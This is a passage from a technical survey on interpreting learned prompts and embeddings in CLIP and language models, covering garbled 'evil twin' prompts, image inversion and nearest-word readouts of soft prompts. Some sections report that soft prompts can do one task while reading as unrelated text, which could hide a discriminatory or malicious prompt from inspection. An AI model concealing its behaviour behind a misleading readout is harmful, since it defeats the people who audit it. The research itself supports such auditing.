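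A text that scores well by exploiting such sensitivities is an adversarial solution. Robust training reduces the problem but changes the encoder. It moved the embeddings of the intact news texts by a squared distance of 6.8, which is small compared with 58. A clearer readout from the robust encoder therefore describes a slightly different model, and some of the quirks that training removed may have been part of how the original model represented text.

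### Did the search fail, or does the encoder ignore word order?

The true caption scores 1, so a search that ends at 0.89 has missed a better answer, as long as its prompt had the right number of positions to hold the caption. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the BLEU scores are also low because CLIP tends to treat a text as an unordered bag of words.

Both explanations can be true. Suppose a caption still scores 0.97 with its words scrambled. Word order then matters only between 0.97 and 1, and a search that stops at 0.89 never reaches that range. Scoring scrambled versions of the 100 captions would show how much of the problem comes from the encoder.

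Other experiments suggest that CLIP's text vectors do record word order, though not very well. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their vectors, which avoids a token-by-token search. It reproduced 28.5% of the test captions exactly from ViT-L/14 vectors. The rate was 48.4% for captions like "a cat and a dog", 17.8% for captions like "a cat to the left of a dog", and only 0.6% for captions like "a cat on the right and a dog on the left".

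A weak decoder could also cause such failures. But when Kamath and colleagues used an encoder they had trained specifically to make captions recoverable, the same kind of decoder got 92.9% right. That encoder's vectors were only somewhat longer (1,024 numbers against 768). A single vector can therefore hold these captions, and much of the loss seems to come from CLIP's encoder.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether a simple classifier can tell which colour an object has from CLIP's vector for an image or for a text such as "blue cylinder and red cube". For scenes of plain geometric shapes, with eight colours to choose from, the classifier was right essentially every time from text vectors and 96% of the time from image vectors. Yet the cosine similarity between an image and its correct caption was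 higher than that for a caption with the colours swapped only 56% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. On two sets of rendered animal pictures, choosing the caption by cosine similarity did no better than guessing.

Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to record which colours were present but not which object had which colour. A classifier still got 85% from those encoders' text vectors, so a high score from text is weaker evidence than it looks. The image vectors give clearer evidence, with 96% against 66% for the deliberately limited encoder. A linear adjustment to the text vectors also made CLIP better at matching colours to objects, which suggests that the information was already there but the comparison between image and text did not use it.

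Suppose a photograph shows an orange square and a blue triangle. Even a perfect search for the text with the highest cosine similarity could return "blue square and orange triangle", although the image vector correctly records which shape has which colour. The text would then be wrong about both the photograph and the model's representation of it.

When the target is an image, researchers also lose the check that made the caption test informative, because no original text exists that scores 1. They can compare a prompt's score with a human caption's, and a lower score shows that the search missed a higher-scoring text. But a prompt that scores higher than the caption may either describe the image vector more accurately or be an adversarial solution, and the cosine similarity doesn't show which.

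### Unreadable prompts that work

Unreadable text is not necessarily a failure, because a string can be meaningless to people and still affect a model much as a sentence does. The evidence for this comes from text-only language models, and it concerns what a prompt makes the model write rather than an embedding.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used the model Vicuna-7B to generate 100 responses to an ordinary prompt. They then searched for another prompt that made those responses as likely as possible. Their search method, GCG, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tests a sample of them, and keeps the best. For comparison, they also used GPT-4 to infer a plain-English prompt from the responses.

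One of the original prompts was "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." GPT-4 guessed "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?" The search produced "Hay jy problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI", after a stray "True" and an unprintable character. Melamed and colleagues compared each prompt with the original using the KL divergence, which is 0 when each response is equally likely under both prompts. The garbled prompt scored 4.3 and GPT-4's fluent guess scored 14.0, so the garbled prompt's effect on the model was much closer to the original's.

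Such a text is also hard to interpret because a reader who sees only the final string can't tell which words the search recovered and which were left over from its starting point. The search seems to have recovered "problem", which appears in the original prompt but not in GPT-4's guess. "Caused" is probably left over, since many of the searches started from GPT-4's guess, which contains the word, and the original prompt doesn't.

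For about 92% of 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess was. Searches from arbitrary tokens did only about as well as GPT-4. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the prompts more fluent, but the match got worse in about 70% of cases. Limiting the vocabulary to common English tokens made no clear difference.

Many of the prompts also work on models that weren't used in the search. GPT-4 graded how well responses to the 100 garbled prompts answered the original questions. It gave the top grade to 75 of Gemini Pro's responses, but to only 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. An adversarial prompt that relied on one network's peculiarities shouldn't transfer this well, so at least some of these prompts must contain something that different models use in similar ways.

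Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tried to find out what that something is by analyzing 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the model Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. They could delete tokens from 73% of the prompts, an average of 2.6 from each, without changing the continuation. These tokens were probably there because the search had ten positions to fill. Some of the remaining tokens were keywords with only a few possible substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers, which the researchers couldn't delete but could replace with any of many unrelated tokens. The last token mattered most, and it usually led naturally into the continuation.

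Two studies partly conflict on whether the odd tokens in garbled prompts matter. In the earlier one, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text and found that garbled prompts were more sensitive to this than ordinary ones, so they rejected the idea that most of the odd tokens are dispensable. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements for each token and found that 76% of tokens had at least one that left the continuation unchanged. Probably a filler token has to be there, but which token it is often doesn't matter. In a readout, a filler would look like a claim about the image even though hundreds of other tokens might have worked as well.

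Duan, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can get facts out of unreadable text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025). They wrote short passages about things that don't exist, so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and searched for garbled versions that two small models could translate back. Five other models then answered questions about the passages. They averaged 98% correct with the original text, 80% with the garbled text and 54% with the original words in random order with some exclamation marks added. On simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 88%, 54% and 27%.

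The comparison with shuffled words is essential because the search started from them. They already carried much of the meaning, and names and numbers often survive in the final string. But the search clearly added something that the models could use. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the relevant words.

A garbled prompt and a natural sentence can produce similar output even though the model processes them differently. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that a small set of a model's internal activations is enough to tell optimized prompts from natural ones. The optimized prompts also consist mostly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in the training data. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that machine-generated prompts activate different units than human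 ones do, although it argues that they don't work merely by chance.

### Images optimized to match a text

Researchers can also run the search in the opposite direction, fixing a text and adjusting an image's pixels until its embedding matches the text's. Anyone can then see whether the image shows what the text describes.

Without further constraints, an image optimized to match a text's embedding usually doesn't resemble what the text describes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that this search mainly produces noise with standard CLIP models. With robustly trained CLIP models, the same simple search produced images with clearly recognizable features of the target text. This is the image version of the LEAF result.

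In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) added several constraints to get recognizable images from standard CLIP. At each step they randomly shifted, rotated, rescaled and recoloured the image, so that a pattern had to score highly under all these changes. They also penalized large differences between neighbouring pixels, and started with a small image that they enlarged during the search. These constraints favour natural-looking images but contain no information about the subject. So when the prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produces a fitting picture, the panda and the chemicals must come from CLIP.

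The images also reproduce the problem with word order. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the search produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog.

The search sometimes turned "A beautiful landscape" into an image that a safety filter flagged as sexual. Kazemi and colleagues looked up which words had embeddings closest to the prompt and found "scenic", "nature" and "mountains". The words closest to the finished image were mostly slurs and obscenities. They had added lists of offensive words to the vocabulary, but the same vocabulary gave harmless words for the prompt. They take the result as a sign of poorly filtered training data, and they may be right. The same result would also be expected if the search had moved into a region where image and text embeddings no longer correspond sensibly.

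Kazemi and colleagues also used the method to look for gender bias. They ran each prompt from 100 different starting points and had a second CLIP model classify the resulting images. "A successful student in university" gave 98 images classified as showing a man. All 100 images of a nurse were classified as showing a woman, and 99 of a firefighter as showing a man. These results are unlikely to depend on one lucky start, but the classifier may share the first CLIP model's biases, especially when an image is ambiguous. Kazemi and colleagues also caution that CLIP's behavior when generating images may not appear in its normal use.

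Even with these constraints, the search can push the similarity score too high. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.61 between the images from Kazemi and colleagues' method and their captions. Prompts and captions score far lower with ordinary pictures, between 0.21 and 0.35, although those figures come from a different CLIP model. When an image matches its caption much better than a photograph does, the search has probably exploited flaws in the encoder. The images were also unrealistic, with an FID of 140, while trained image generators in the same comparison scored between 12 and 28. FID measures how far a set of images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

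D'Orazio and colleagues' method reaches a lower cosine, 0.39, but a much better FID, 73. It improves the FID partly by adding detail from coarse to fine and partly by using real photographs. Given a caption, it searches a large collection for the image whose caption is most similar and starts from a blurred copy of that image. It then uses nearby image-caption pairs to move the target towards the image side of the modality gap, and pulls the result towards the embeddings of similar photographs.

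Removing the pull towards real photographs, together with the coarse-to-fine schedule, raised the cosine from 0.39 to 0.50 in a smaller test and made the images less realistic. (Constraints don't always lower the cosine. Removing the schedule alone made both measures worse.)

Using photographs weakens the method as a way of reading CLIP. If the search for "Machu Picchu shrouded in mist" starts from a blurred photograph of Machu Picchu, the mountains in the final picture may come from the photograph. D'Orazio and colleagues also tested a version that starts from random values instead of retrieved photographs. Its FID was 93, worse than the 73 with photographs but still much better than that of Kazemi and colleagues' method, so the photographs account for only part of the realism. FID doesn't measure how much of the content comes from the photographs.

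The same problem appears when the target is a vision-language model's answer. In *MIMIC*, Jain and Stergiou (2025) adjust an image until the model gives a chosen answer, such as "tiger", when asked whether the image shows a tiger or a dog. Optimizing for the answer alone gave very unnatural images, with an FID of 422 for a model based on LLaMA3-8B. Adding a constraint on the vision encoder's internal activations lowered the FID to 317, and adding smoothness and other generic image constraints lowered it to 178.

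The activation constraint pushes the average and spread of each layer's activations towards values that Jain and Stergiou measured on pictures of the target. These pictures can be real or come from an image generator prompted for a photorealistic image of it. When the search for "macaw" produces green and red feathers, the colours may therefore come from what the VLM associates with the word or from the macaw pictures used to set the constraint. Searching for "tiger" with activation statistics from macaws would help to distinguish these explanations.

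## Do the nearest words show what a soft prompt means?

The nearest words are a poor guide to what a soft prompt means, although they sometimes hint at its subject. The oldest way of reading a soft prompt is to compare each learned vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and print the closest token. Unlike PEZ, this method doesn't score the printed words during the search, so they are only a guess at the prompt's meaning.

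"Closest" can mean the highest cosine similarity, the largest dot product or the smallest distance. All three give the same token if the token vectors have equal lengths, but otherwise they can give different ones.

### Early readings, and CoOp

The first results looked fairly promising. In text-only experiments, Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens nearest to a learned vector often belonged together, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". The tokens nearest to random vectors did not form such groups. Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions often had "science" and "technology" among their nearest words, and about a fifth of the questions were about nature or science.

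The groups are weaker evidence than they seem, because a vector that starts at "entirely" and stays nearest to it will have "completely" close by, whatever it has learned. The task's possible answers are stronger evidence. They appeared among the neighbours even when the vectors had started elsewhere, so training must have put them there. However, the prompts made little sense when read as sequences.

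The same lookup gave murkier results for CLIP. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduced CoOp, which learns soft prompts for sorting images into classes. People usually do this with a prompt such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of a class. CoOp keeps the class name and replaces the words before it with M learned vectors:

tᵢ = [v₁] [v₂] … [v_M] [name of class i]

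CLIP embeds one such prompt for each class and compares them all with the image x:

p(i | x) = exp(cos(f(tᵢ), g(x)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(tⱼ), g(x)) / τ)

Here f is the text encoder, g is the image encoder, and 1/τ is the factor CLIP learned for scaling the cosines. Training changes only the vectors to make the right class more probable, using up to 16 labelled images per class. In the standard version, all classes share the same 16 vectors, which contain 8,192 numbers in total.

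Unlike a PEZ prompt, a CoOp prompt therefore doesn't stand in for one image. At most, its vectors could show what CLIP needs, besides the class names, to classify a whole collection of images.

For a collection of cats and dogs, the list of nearest words began with "tosc", "judge", "fluffy", "cart", "harlan" and "paw". "Fluffy", "paw" and, further down, "snuggle" are unlikely to be there by chance. Zhou and colleagues also count "pretty" as relevant to a collection of textures, but that word would suit almost any collection.

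Zhou and colleagues also tried starting four vectors from the tokens of "a photo of a". After training, the nearest words were mostly still those four. Averaged over 11 collections, these prompts had the same accuracy as prompts that started from random numbers (72.65%), so the starting words greatly changed how the prompts read without changing their average accuracy. The researchers suggest that the vectors may have meanings beyond the existing vocabulary, and draw no firm conclusion from the nearest words.

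### Solving one task while reading as another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how wrong the nearest words can be. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2, a text-only model, on five classification tasks, and at the same time pulled each prompt towards a text that had nothing to do with the task:

loss = task loss + γ · (1/L) · Σ ‖vₗ − eₗ‖²

Here vₗ is the learned vector at position l, eₗ is the vector of the target text's token at that position, and L is the number of positions. The constant γ, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull.

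The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. Each search started at its target text, so it had to find a good prompt without straying far. For comparison, Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts of the same length, from the same starting points, without the pull. The averages were:

| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the unrelated text |
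|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Pulling the prompts toward unrelated text lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, and their nearest words almost reproduced that text. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words exactly matched an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. Another graded film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of C++ code.

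The few words that did change may carry some information about the task, even when the rest carry none. In a sentence about "passive sheep", the nearest words of one film-review prompt had "terrible" in place of "passive". "Terrible" also appeared in the middle of the C++ code. One news prompt gained the word "Category", though another gained "Messi". But a reader can only pick out these words by knowing the starting text.

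Khashabi and colleagues then wrote five correct descriptions of each task and pulled prompts towards those instead. Relative to prompts without the pull, accuracy fell by about 1.6% for correct descriptions and about 1.4% for irrelevant texts. If nearest words had much to do with what a prompt does, correct descriptions should have lowered accuracy less than irrelevant texts such as a line of code.

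This is partly because each token is the nearest word for a whole region of vectors around it. In the three-token example used earlier to explain PEZ, "dog" was at (0.8, 0.6), "soup" at (1, 0) and "sofa" at (0, 1). "Dog" is the nearest word to both (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7), and to infinitely many other vectors. But the model receives the vector itself, and its many layers can turn small differences in the input into large differences in the output. For the version of GPT-2 in these experiments, a 14-token prompt has 17,920 adjustable numbers, and they can all change a little without changing any of the nearest words.

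Two further results fit this account. The relative loss of accuracy on two-grade film reviews shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Prompts of four tokens couldn't do both jobs well, since their overlap with the target text stayed below 60%.

The experiment shows that the nearest words can be completely wrong about an effective prompt. It doesn't show that they usually are, since ordinary training has no term pulling the vectors towards a misleading text. But the possibility is enough to rule them out as a safety check. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that ranks job applicants with a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority, while showing its customers a harmless description taken from the nearest words. The experiments covered only GPT-2, but CLIP and vision-language models also store one vector per token, so the argument about regions applies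 to them too.

### Vectors that are far from every word

Khashabi and colleagues kept their vectors close to real tokens. Otherwise, soft prompts may end up far from every real token. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts for language models occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those containing natural language. They conclude that comparing soft prompts directly with words may be misleading, and that unreadable prompts could hide malicious changes to a model's behaviour.

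Experiments in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) confirm that sequences of vectors outside the token alphabet can be very effective prompts. But Patel and colleagues point out that rounding these vectors to tokens loses a lot of information.

The blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a four-vector soft prompt that made Google's Gemma 3 4B answer almost exactly as if it had received the instruction "Be concise". The prompt's nearest words were "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". All had a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the prompt's vectors.

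Whether 0.09 is close or distant depends on how similar unrelated vectors would be.

### Why the starting word survives

The largest set of nearest-word readings comes from *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of text tasks that used soft prompts to copy skills from one model to another. The teacher is a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The student is the same model before that training, and it stays frozen. A soft prompt of 256 vectors is trained on the teacher's answers to make the student respond like the teacher.

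Zhang and colleagues looked up the nearest words of such prompts in six models. In every model, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as their nearest word, even though the vectors in five of the models had moved a long way. In those five, the median cosine similarity between a vector and its starting token had dropped to between 0.25 and 0.34.

These two findings are compatible because there is so much room in a high-dimensional space. Suppose training adds something to a starting vector that is perpendicular to it and r times as long. The cosine between the new vector and the old one is then

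1 / √(1 + r²)

For a cosine of 0.3, r is about 3.2, so the learned part is more than three times as long as the original vector. The original accounts for only 9% of the new vector's squared length.

For another token to become the nearest word, it would have to beat 0.3. If the directions were random, that would be extremely unlikely. In d dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which for d = 4,096 is 1/64, or 0.016. The largest cosine among N random tokens is roughly

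√(2 ln N / d)

With 150,000 tokens, the formula gives about 0.08, which is a slight overestimate. The starting token's similarity is 0.3, nearly four times that of the next closest token, so it remains the nearest word.

The same calculation for other sizes of model gives:

| Vector length and vocabulary | Typical cosine | Largest cosine | Relative length of learned part at which the starting token loses first place |
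|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 numbers, 150,000 tokens | 0.016 | 0.08 | 13 times |
| 2,560 numbers, 262,000 tokens (Gemma 3 4B) | 0.020 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| 512 numbers, 49,152 tokens (CLIP in CoOp) | 0.044 | 0.21 | 5 times |

In the Gemma example, a similarity of 0.09 is therefore about what the best match would score if the soft prompt were unrelated to every word. "London" is the closest of 262,000 poor matches. The CLIP row suggests why "a photo of a" were still the nearest words after CoOp's training. The learned part could be up to about five times as long as the original token vector before another word became nearer.

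Token vectors in real vocabularies aren't random, however. Related tokens lie close together, and the vectors often share a common direction that makes them all more similar. Training doesn't move the prompt vectors at random either. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes were concentrated in fewer directions than in shuffled or random comparisons. So the calculation explains how a starting word can remain the nearest word after a large change, but it can't predict how many will.

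A real vocabulary can depart far from this picture. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* trained four prompts of ten vectors each to make a small Qwen3-VL model, working without images, add or multiply the numbers in a list. The prompts covered addition and multiplication of one-digit and two-digit numbers, and with them the model gave the exact answer between 86% and 100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

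A similarity of 0.8 is far higher than the random calculation would predict, but the readout still isn't faithful, because the nearest word was the same for adding and multiplying.

### Replacing the vectors with their words

A more direct test is to replace the learned vectors with their nearest words and see whether the prompt still works. The Qwen3-VL study did this with its object-detection prompts. On six of eight picture collections, the nearest tokens kept about a third of the soft prompt's improvement. (The main text describes this as "most of the adaptation", but the appendix gives 33%.) For lacrosse pictures, for example, the detection score was 14.2 without a soft prompt, 24.0 with it and 17.6 with the nearest tokens. On the other two collections, the nearest tokens did worse than no soft prompt at all.

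Even that third is difficult to interpret. The vectors started as the token for a single space, and their nearest token is usually still that space. The comparison does not include plain spaces in the same positions, so some of the improvement may not come from what the vectors learned.

Words may also be the wrong place to look for the meaning of a vision-language model's soft prompt. When the researchers removed the class name from the question, so that the soft prompt had to supply it, the text tokens nearest to the trained vectors stayed close to the starting point. But when they searched the vectors of small image patches instead, the nearest ones showed the object. For an image model, this is a more useful readout than the word list, although someone still has to interpret the patches. The nearest patches also worked poorly as replacements for the soft prompt. They averaged 5.3, below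 both the nearest tokens (9.9) and no soft prompt (8.9), and on three collections the model produced no usable detections. Those tests used prompts trained with the class name present, so the vectors did not have to represent the object.

Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS, the exception among their six models, allow a similar comparison. Its vectors had a median cosine of 0.999 with their starting tokens, so they had typically turned by less than three degrees. Nearest words should therefore be most likely to give an adequate translation in this case.

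To measure the prompt's effect, they gave teacher and student the same worked answers to 100 mathematics questions and compared how probable each model found every possible next token. The share of the gap that a prompted student closes is

G = 100 · (1 − KL(teacher, prompted student) / KL(teacher, student))

where KL is the divergence between the two models' predictions. The trained soft prompt lowered the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030 and closed 86.8% of the gap. The same prompt before training, when it consisted of its starting tokens, closed 2%. Almost all of the effect therefore came from changes that the nearest words don't register. These could be small changes of direction or changes in length, which the cosine ignores.

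Next, Zhang and colleagues worked out from the student's output what the soft prompt was doing. The soft prompt made tokens such as "But", "Check" and a question mark more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. The student had begun to check its intermediate results, as the teacher does. They put this behavior into an instruction telling the model not to conclude too quickly and to check each result before moving on. The instruction closed 2.1% of the gap. A longer version closed 1.6%, and a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%.

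Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a soft prompt doesn't learn a message that can be put into words seems too strong. They tried two written versions of the idea on one soft prompt, and a long or carefully optimized text might do better. Their own description, that the prompt makes the student check its work, appears to be accurate. The experiment shows that an accurate description of a prompt's effect won't necessarily reproduce that effect when used as an instruction. Telling a pianist to play with a light touch, for example, won't reproduce another pianist's performance, even if "a light touch" describes it correctly. So a text's poor score as a prompt is weak evidence against it as a description. The nearest words work neither as a prompt nor as a description, since they are mostly random starting tokens and don't describe checking one's work.

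### Rewriting a CLIP prompt as a weighted word list

Researchers can interpret the embedding that CLIP's text encoder produces for the whole prompt, rather than looking up each input vector separately. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, do this for CoOp with a method called PromptSpLiCE. SpLiCE expresses a CLIP embedding as a weighted combination of words, and PromptSpLiCE applies it to the embedding of a prompt, including the class name, before and after training.

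The dictionary consists of the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of image captions. CLIP embeds each word, and the method subtracts the average of these embeddings, because CLIP's text embeddings have a large part in common that would otherwise hide the differences. It treats the prompt's embedding in the same way, rescales everything to length 1, and looks for weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

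½ ‖C w − z‖² + λ Σ wⱼ, with every wⱼ at least 0

C holds the word embeddings and z is the prompt's embedding. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total weight, which drives most weights to zero, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The words with the largest weights form the readout.

This has an advantage over nearest tokens because it describes the encoder's output, which CLIP compares with images. Comparing two lists also shows what training changed, which a single list of nearest words can't show.

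Kamiya and colleagues started CoOp from "A photo of a" plus the class name and trained it on 11 image collections, improving accuracy on all of them. On average, only 1.6 of the ten words with the largest weights before training were still in the top ten afterward, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100.

The largest change was in EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where only 0.3 of the top ten words remained. For its class "Annual Crop Land", the list before training included "farmland" and "crops". After training, those words had dropped below rank 100, and "defend" and "baseman" (a baseball position) ranked highly. Accuracy on EuroSAT rose by 60.3 percentage points over the same training. Other classes kept more of their original words. For a class of Fiat convertibles, "Fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "poles" and "typewriter" moved up near the top too.

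"Baseman" rose for crop land, but also for "lined", a class of textures in a different collection. Its rise therefore probably reflects a general effect of CoOp training on prompts, or a quirk of the dictionary, and doesn't show that CLIP came to associate crop land with baseball. The dictionary may also have few words suited to satellite pictures, as Kamiya and colleagues note.

Their main caution is that the decomposition may be unstable. Many dictionary words have similar embeddings, so different sets of words can reconstruct the same prompt about equally well. If "crops" and "farmland" are nearly interchangeable, a slight change in the prompt can move the weight from one to the other. Some of the turnover in the top ten may therefore come from the fitting procedure. To judge the figure of 1.6, one would need to know how many words stay in the top ten after a small random change to the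 prompt, or after a second training run with a different seed.

The top ten words are also a small part of the full description. For the trained prompts, it takes about 450 words to reconstruct the original embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a concise explanation. They didn't measure how much of the embedding the top ten words capture, so the 0.98 applies only to the longer list.

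They also found that accuracy tended to rise more on collections whose word lists changed more, with a correlation of 0.64. They call this result exploratory because it is based on 11 collections and EuroSAT is extreme on both measures.

Even a perfectly stable word list might not describe crop land. CoOp trains the crop prompt to be closer to pictures of crops than the prompts for EuroSAT's nine other classes are, and all ten prompts share the same learned vectors. A prompt can improve by moving away from the other prompts in a direction that has little to do with farming. "Farmland" could drop off the list because it also fits pastures and orchards, so it helps CLIP recognize farmland but not tell one kind from another.

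## Can a model put its own soft prompt into words?

A model can sometimes put its own soft prompt into words, but some of those words may come from the question, the picture or the starting values of the prompt's vectors. A nearest-word lookup gives one word per vector and leaves out everything the model does with the soft prompt after receiving it. The alternative is to run the vectors through the model's layers, where they can combine, and have the model describe them in a sentence of any length.

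It isn't obvious that this should work, because training rewards a soft prompt only for its effect on the model's answers.

### InSPEcT, step by step

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, tested the idea on text-only models from the Llama family. Their method, InSPEcT, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, runs the same model twice:

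1. Give the model the soft prompt, which is n vectors long, and save the n internal vectors it produces at one of its layers.
2. Start a second run with a text that lists a few other tasks and their labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End the text with n copies of the placeholder "x".
3. At a chosen layer of this second run, replace the placeholders' internal vectors with the saved ones.
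4. Let the model continue the text.

The listed tasks set a pattern, so if the model processes the soft prompt as a task description, it should continue with a description and labels in the same format.

Ramati and colleagues used four of the five classification tasks from the *Prompt Waywardness* experiments. They dropped the fifth, which classifies the type of answer a question needs, because its soft prompts worked poorly. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies during training. They scored the descriptions by class rate, which is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description, and by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the closest of eight to ten reference descriptions, ignoring common words such as "the". Four graduate students also rated 218 descriptions, and their ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at 0.66.

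The best descriptions contained every label and had a word overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. One, for film reviews with two grades, was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions generally got better as the soft prompt's accuracy rose, even though the kinds of question stayed the same, so the text must depend on the soft prompt's vectors. Longer soft prompts were also easier to describe.

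The class rate is a lenient measure because it doesn't penalize extra labels. "Positive, negative, or neutral" gets full marks for a task that has no neutral grade. When Ramati and colleagues removed the listed tasks from the second run, one description of a news prompt began "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports! Politics! Science! Health!" and went on to fashion and travel. It includes all four correct labels, so they didn't come from the listed tasks. But a reader who didn't know the task couldn't tell them from the other news sections.

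The descriptions were also unreliable as prompts. When a list of news topics replaced a soft prompt that had 95% accuracy, accuracy fell to 8.4%. Guessing among the four topics would get about 25%, so the model probably often failed to answer with a label. For film reviews, the description got 75% and the soft prompt got 90%. But as noted earlier, a poor score as a prompt is only weak evidence against a description.

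### The biased features

A description of a task isn't very useful to someone who already knows it, so Ramati and colleagues also tried to find out how soft prompts solve a task. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words in SNLI happen to occur more often with one label, so a model can learn to rely on those words instead of comparing the sentences.

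One study trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and changed the text of the second run to ask what features the task uses for each label. From early in training, words known to be shortcuts appeared in the answers more often than they had before training. Other common words and randomly chosen words became slightly rarer.

They then checked whether the soft prompts relied on these shortcuts. If the second sentence follows from the first in 65% of the pairs containing the word "outside", but the model predicts this for 70% of them, the bias is five percentage points. The bias towards a shortcut word's label was usually positive when the word appeared in the description, and averaged about zero when it didn't.

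This is the best evidence for InSPEcT because it compares the descriptions with the model's behaviour, and not just with what people know about the task. The difference is highly significant (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹), but the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence because many of the data points come from successive versions of the same ten soft prompts. The result is also only a correlation. Ramati and colleagues suggest that future work could test for causation by editing a description, turning it back into a soft prompt and checking whether performance changes.

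Omissions are harder to interpret. For five-grade film reviews, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts may not capture the full range of grades. With the soft prompts, the model labeled 50.1% of "terrible" reviews "bad", but it labeled another 43.1% correctly, so it could still use a label that the descriptions often left out.

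### How much depends on the choice of layers

InSPEcT requires choosing a layer to copy from and a layer to copy into, which gives 1,024 combinations in a 32-layer model. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that most combinations produce nonsense. They picked the combination that worked best on soft prompts whose tasks they knew, then applied it to new ones. Each new soft prompt sorted sentences into five related categories, and InSPEcT recovered none of the labels.

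For a soft prompt about musical instruments, InSPEcT produced the description "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe". Ramati and colleagues' list of example tasks includes almost the same sentence, so the description probably came from the question rather than the soft prompt.

Searching the combinations separately for each soft prompt would mean 1,024 attempts, so one description may resemble the expected answer by luck. For a soft prompt of unknown purpose, there is also no expected answer to guide the choice.

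Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into task descriptions. Their translator recovered 80% of the labels in the new sorting tasks. In a more varied set of tasks, its descriptions, used as prompts, reached 32% of the soft prompts' average score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's. Human-written instructions had a similar score to the translator's descriptions, about 0.2 on the training tasks compared with 0.22 on the test tasks, where the soft prompts scored about 0.7.

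The translator can also produce fluent descriptions that are completely wrong. It described a soft prompt for grading film reviews on a five-point scale as sorting sentences into invitations, requests to retweet and other information. Its training descriptions covered only what each task was, so it did not learn to describe how a soft prompt solves the task.

### A soft prompt in a vision-language model

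The main multimodal evidence comes from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the September 2026 study of object detection with Qwen3-VL. The image patches nearest to the learned vectors showed the object when the question left out its name, but not when the question included it, as in the main experiments. The researchers conclude that in the second case the vectors act as general instructions, because naming the object again would be redundant. This is plausible, but the missing match shows only that the vectors don't resemble patches of the object, not that they act as instructions.

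Asking the model directly didn't help. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL to describe the learned vectors, it usually described the nearest token, the space character that the vectors had started from. When the prompt also included the picture and the usual question, the vectors led the model to list detections instead of explaining anything.

The researchers' solution, SOFT2HARD, gets the text indirectly:

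1. With the soft prompt active, ask the model to describe the objects being detected in each training picture.
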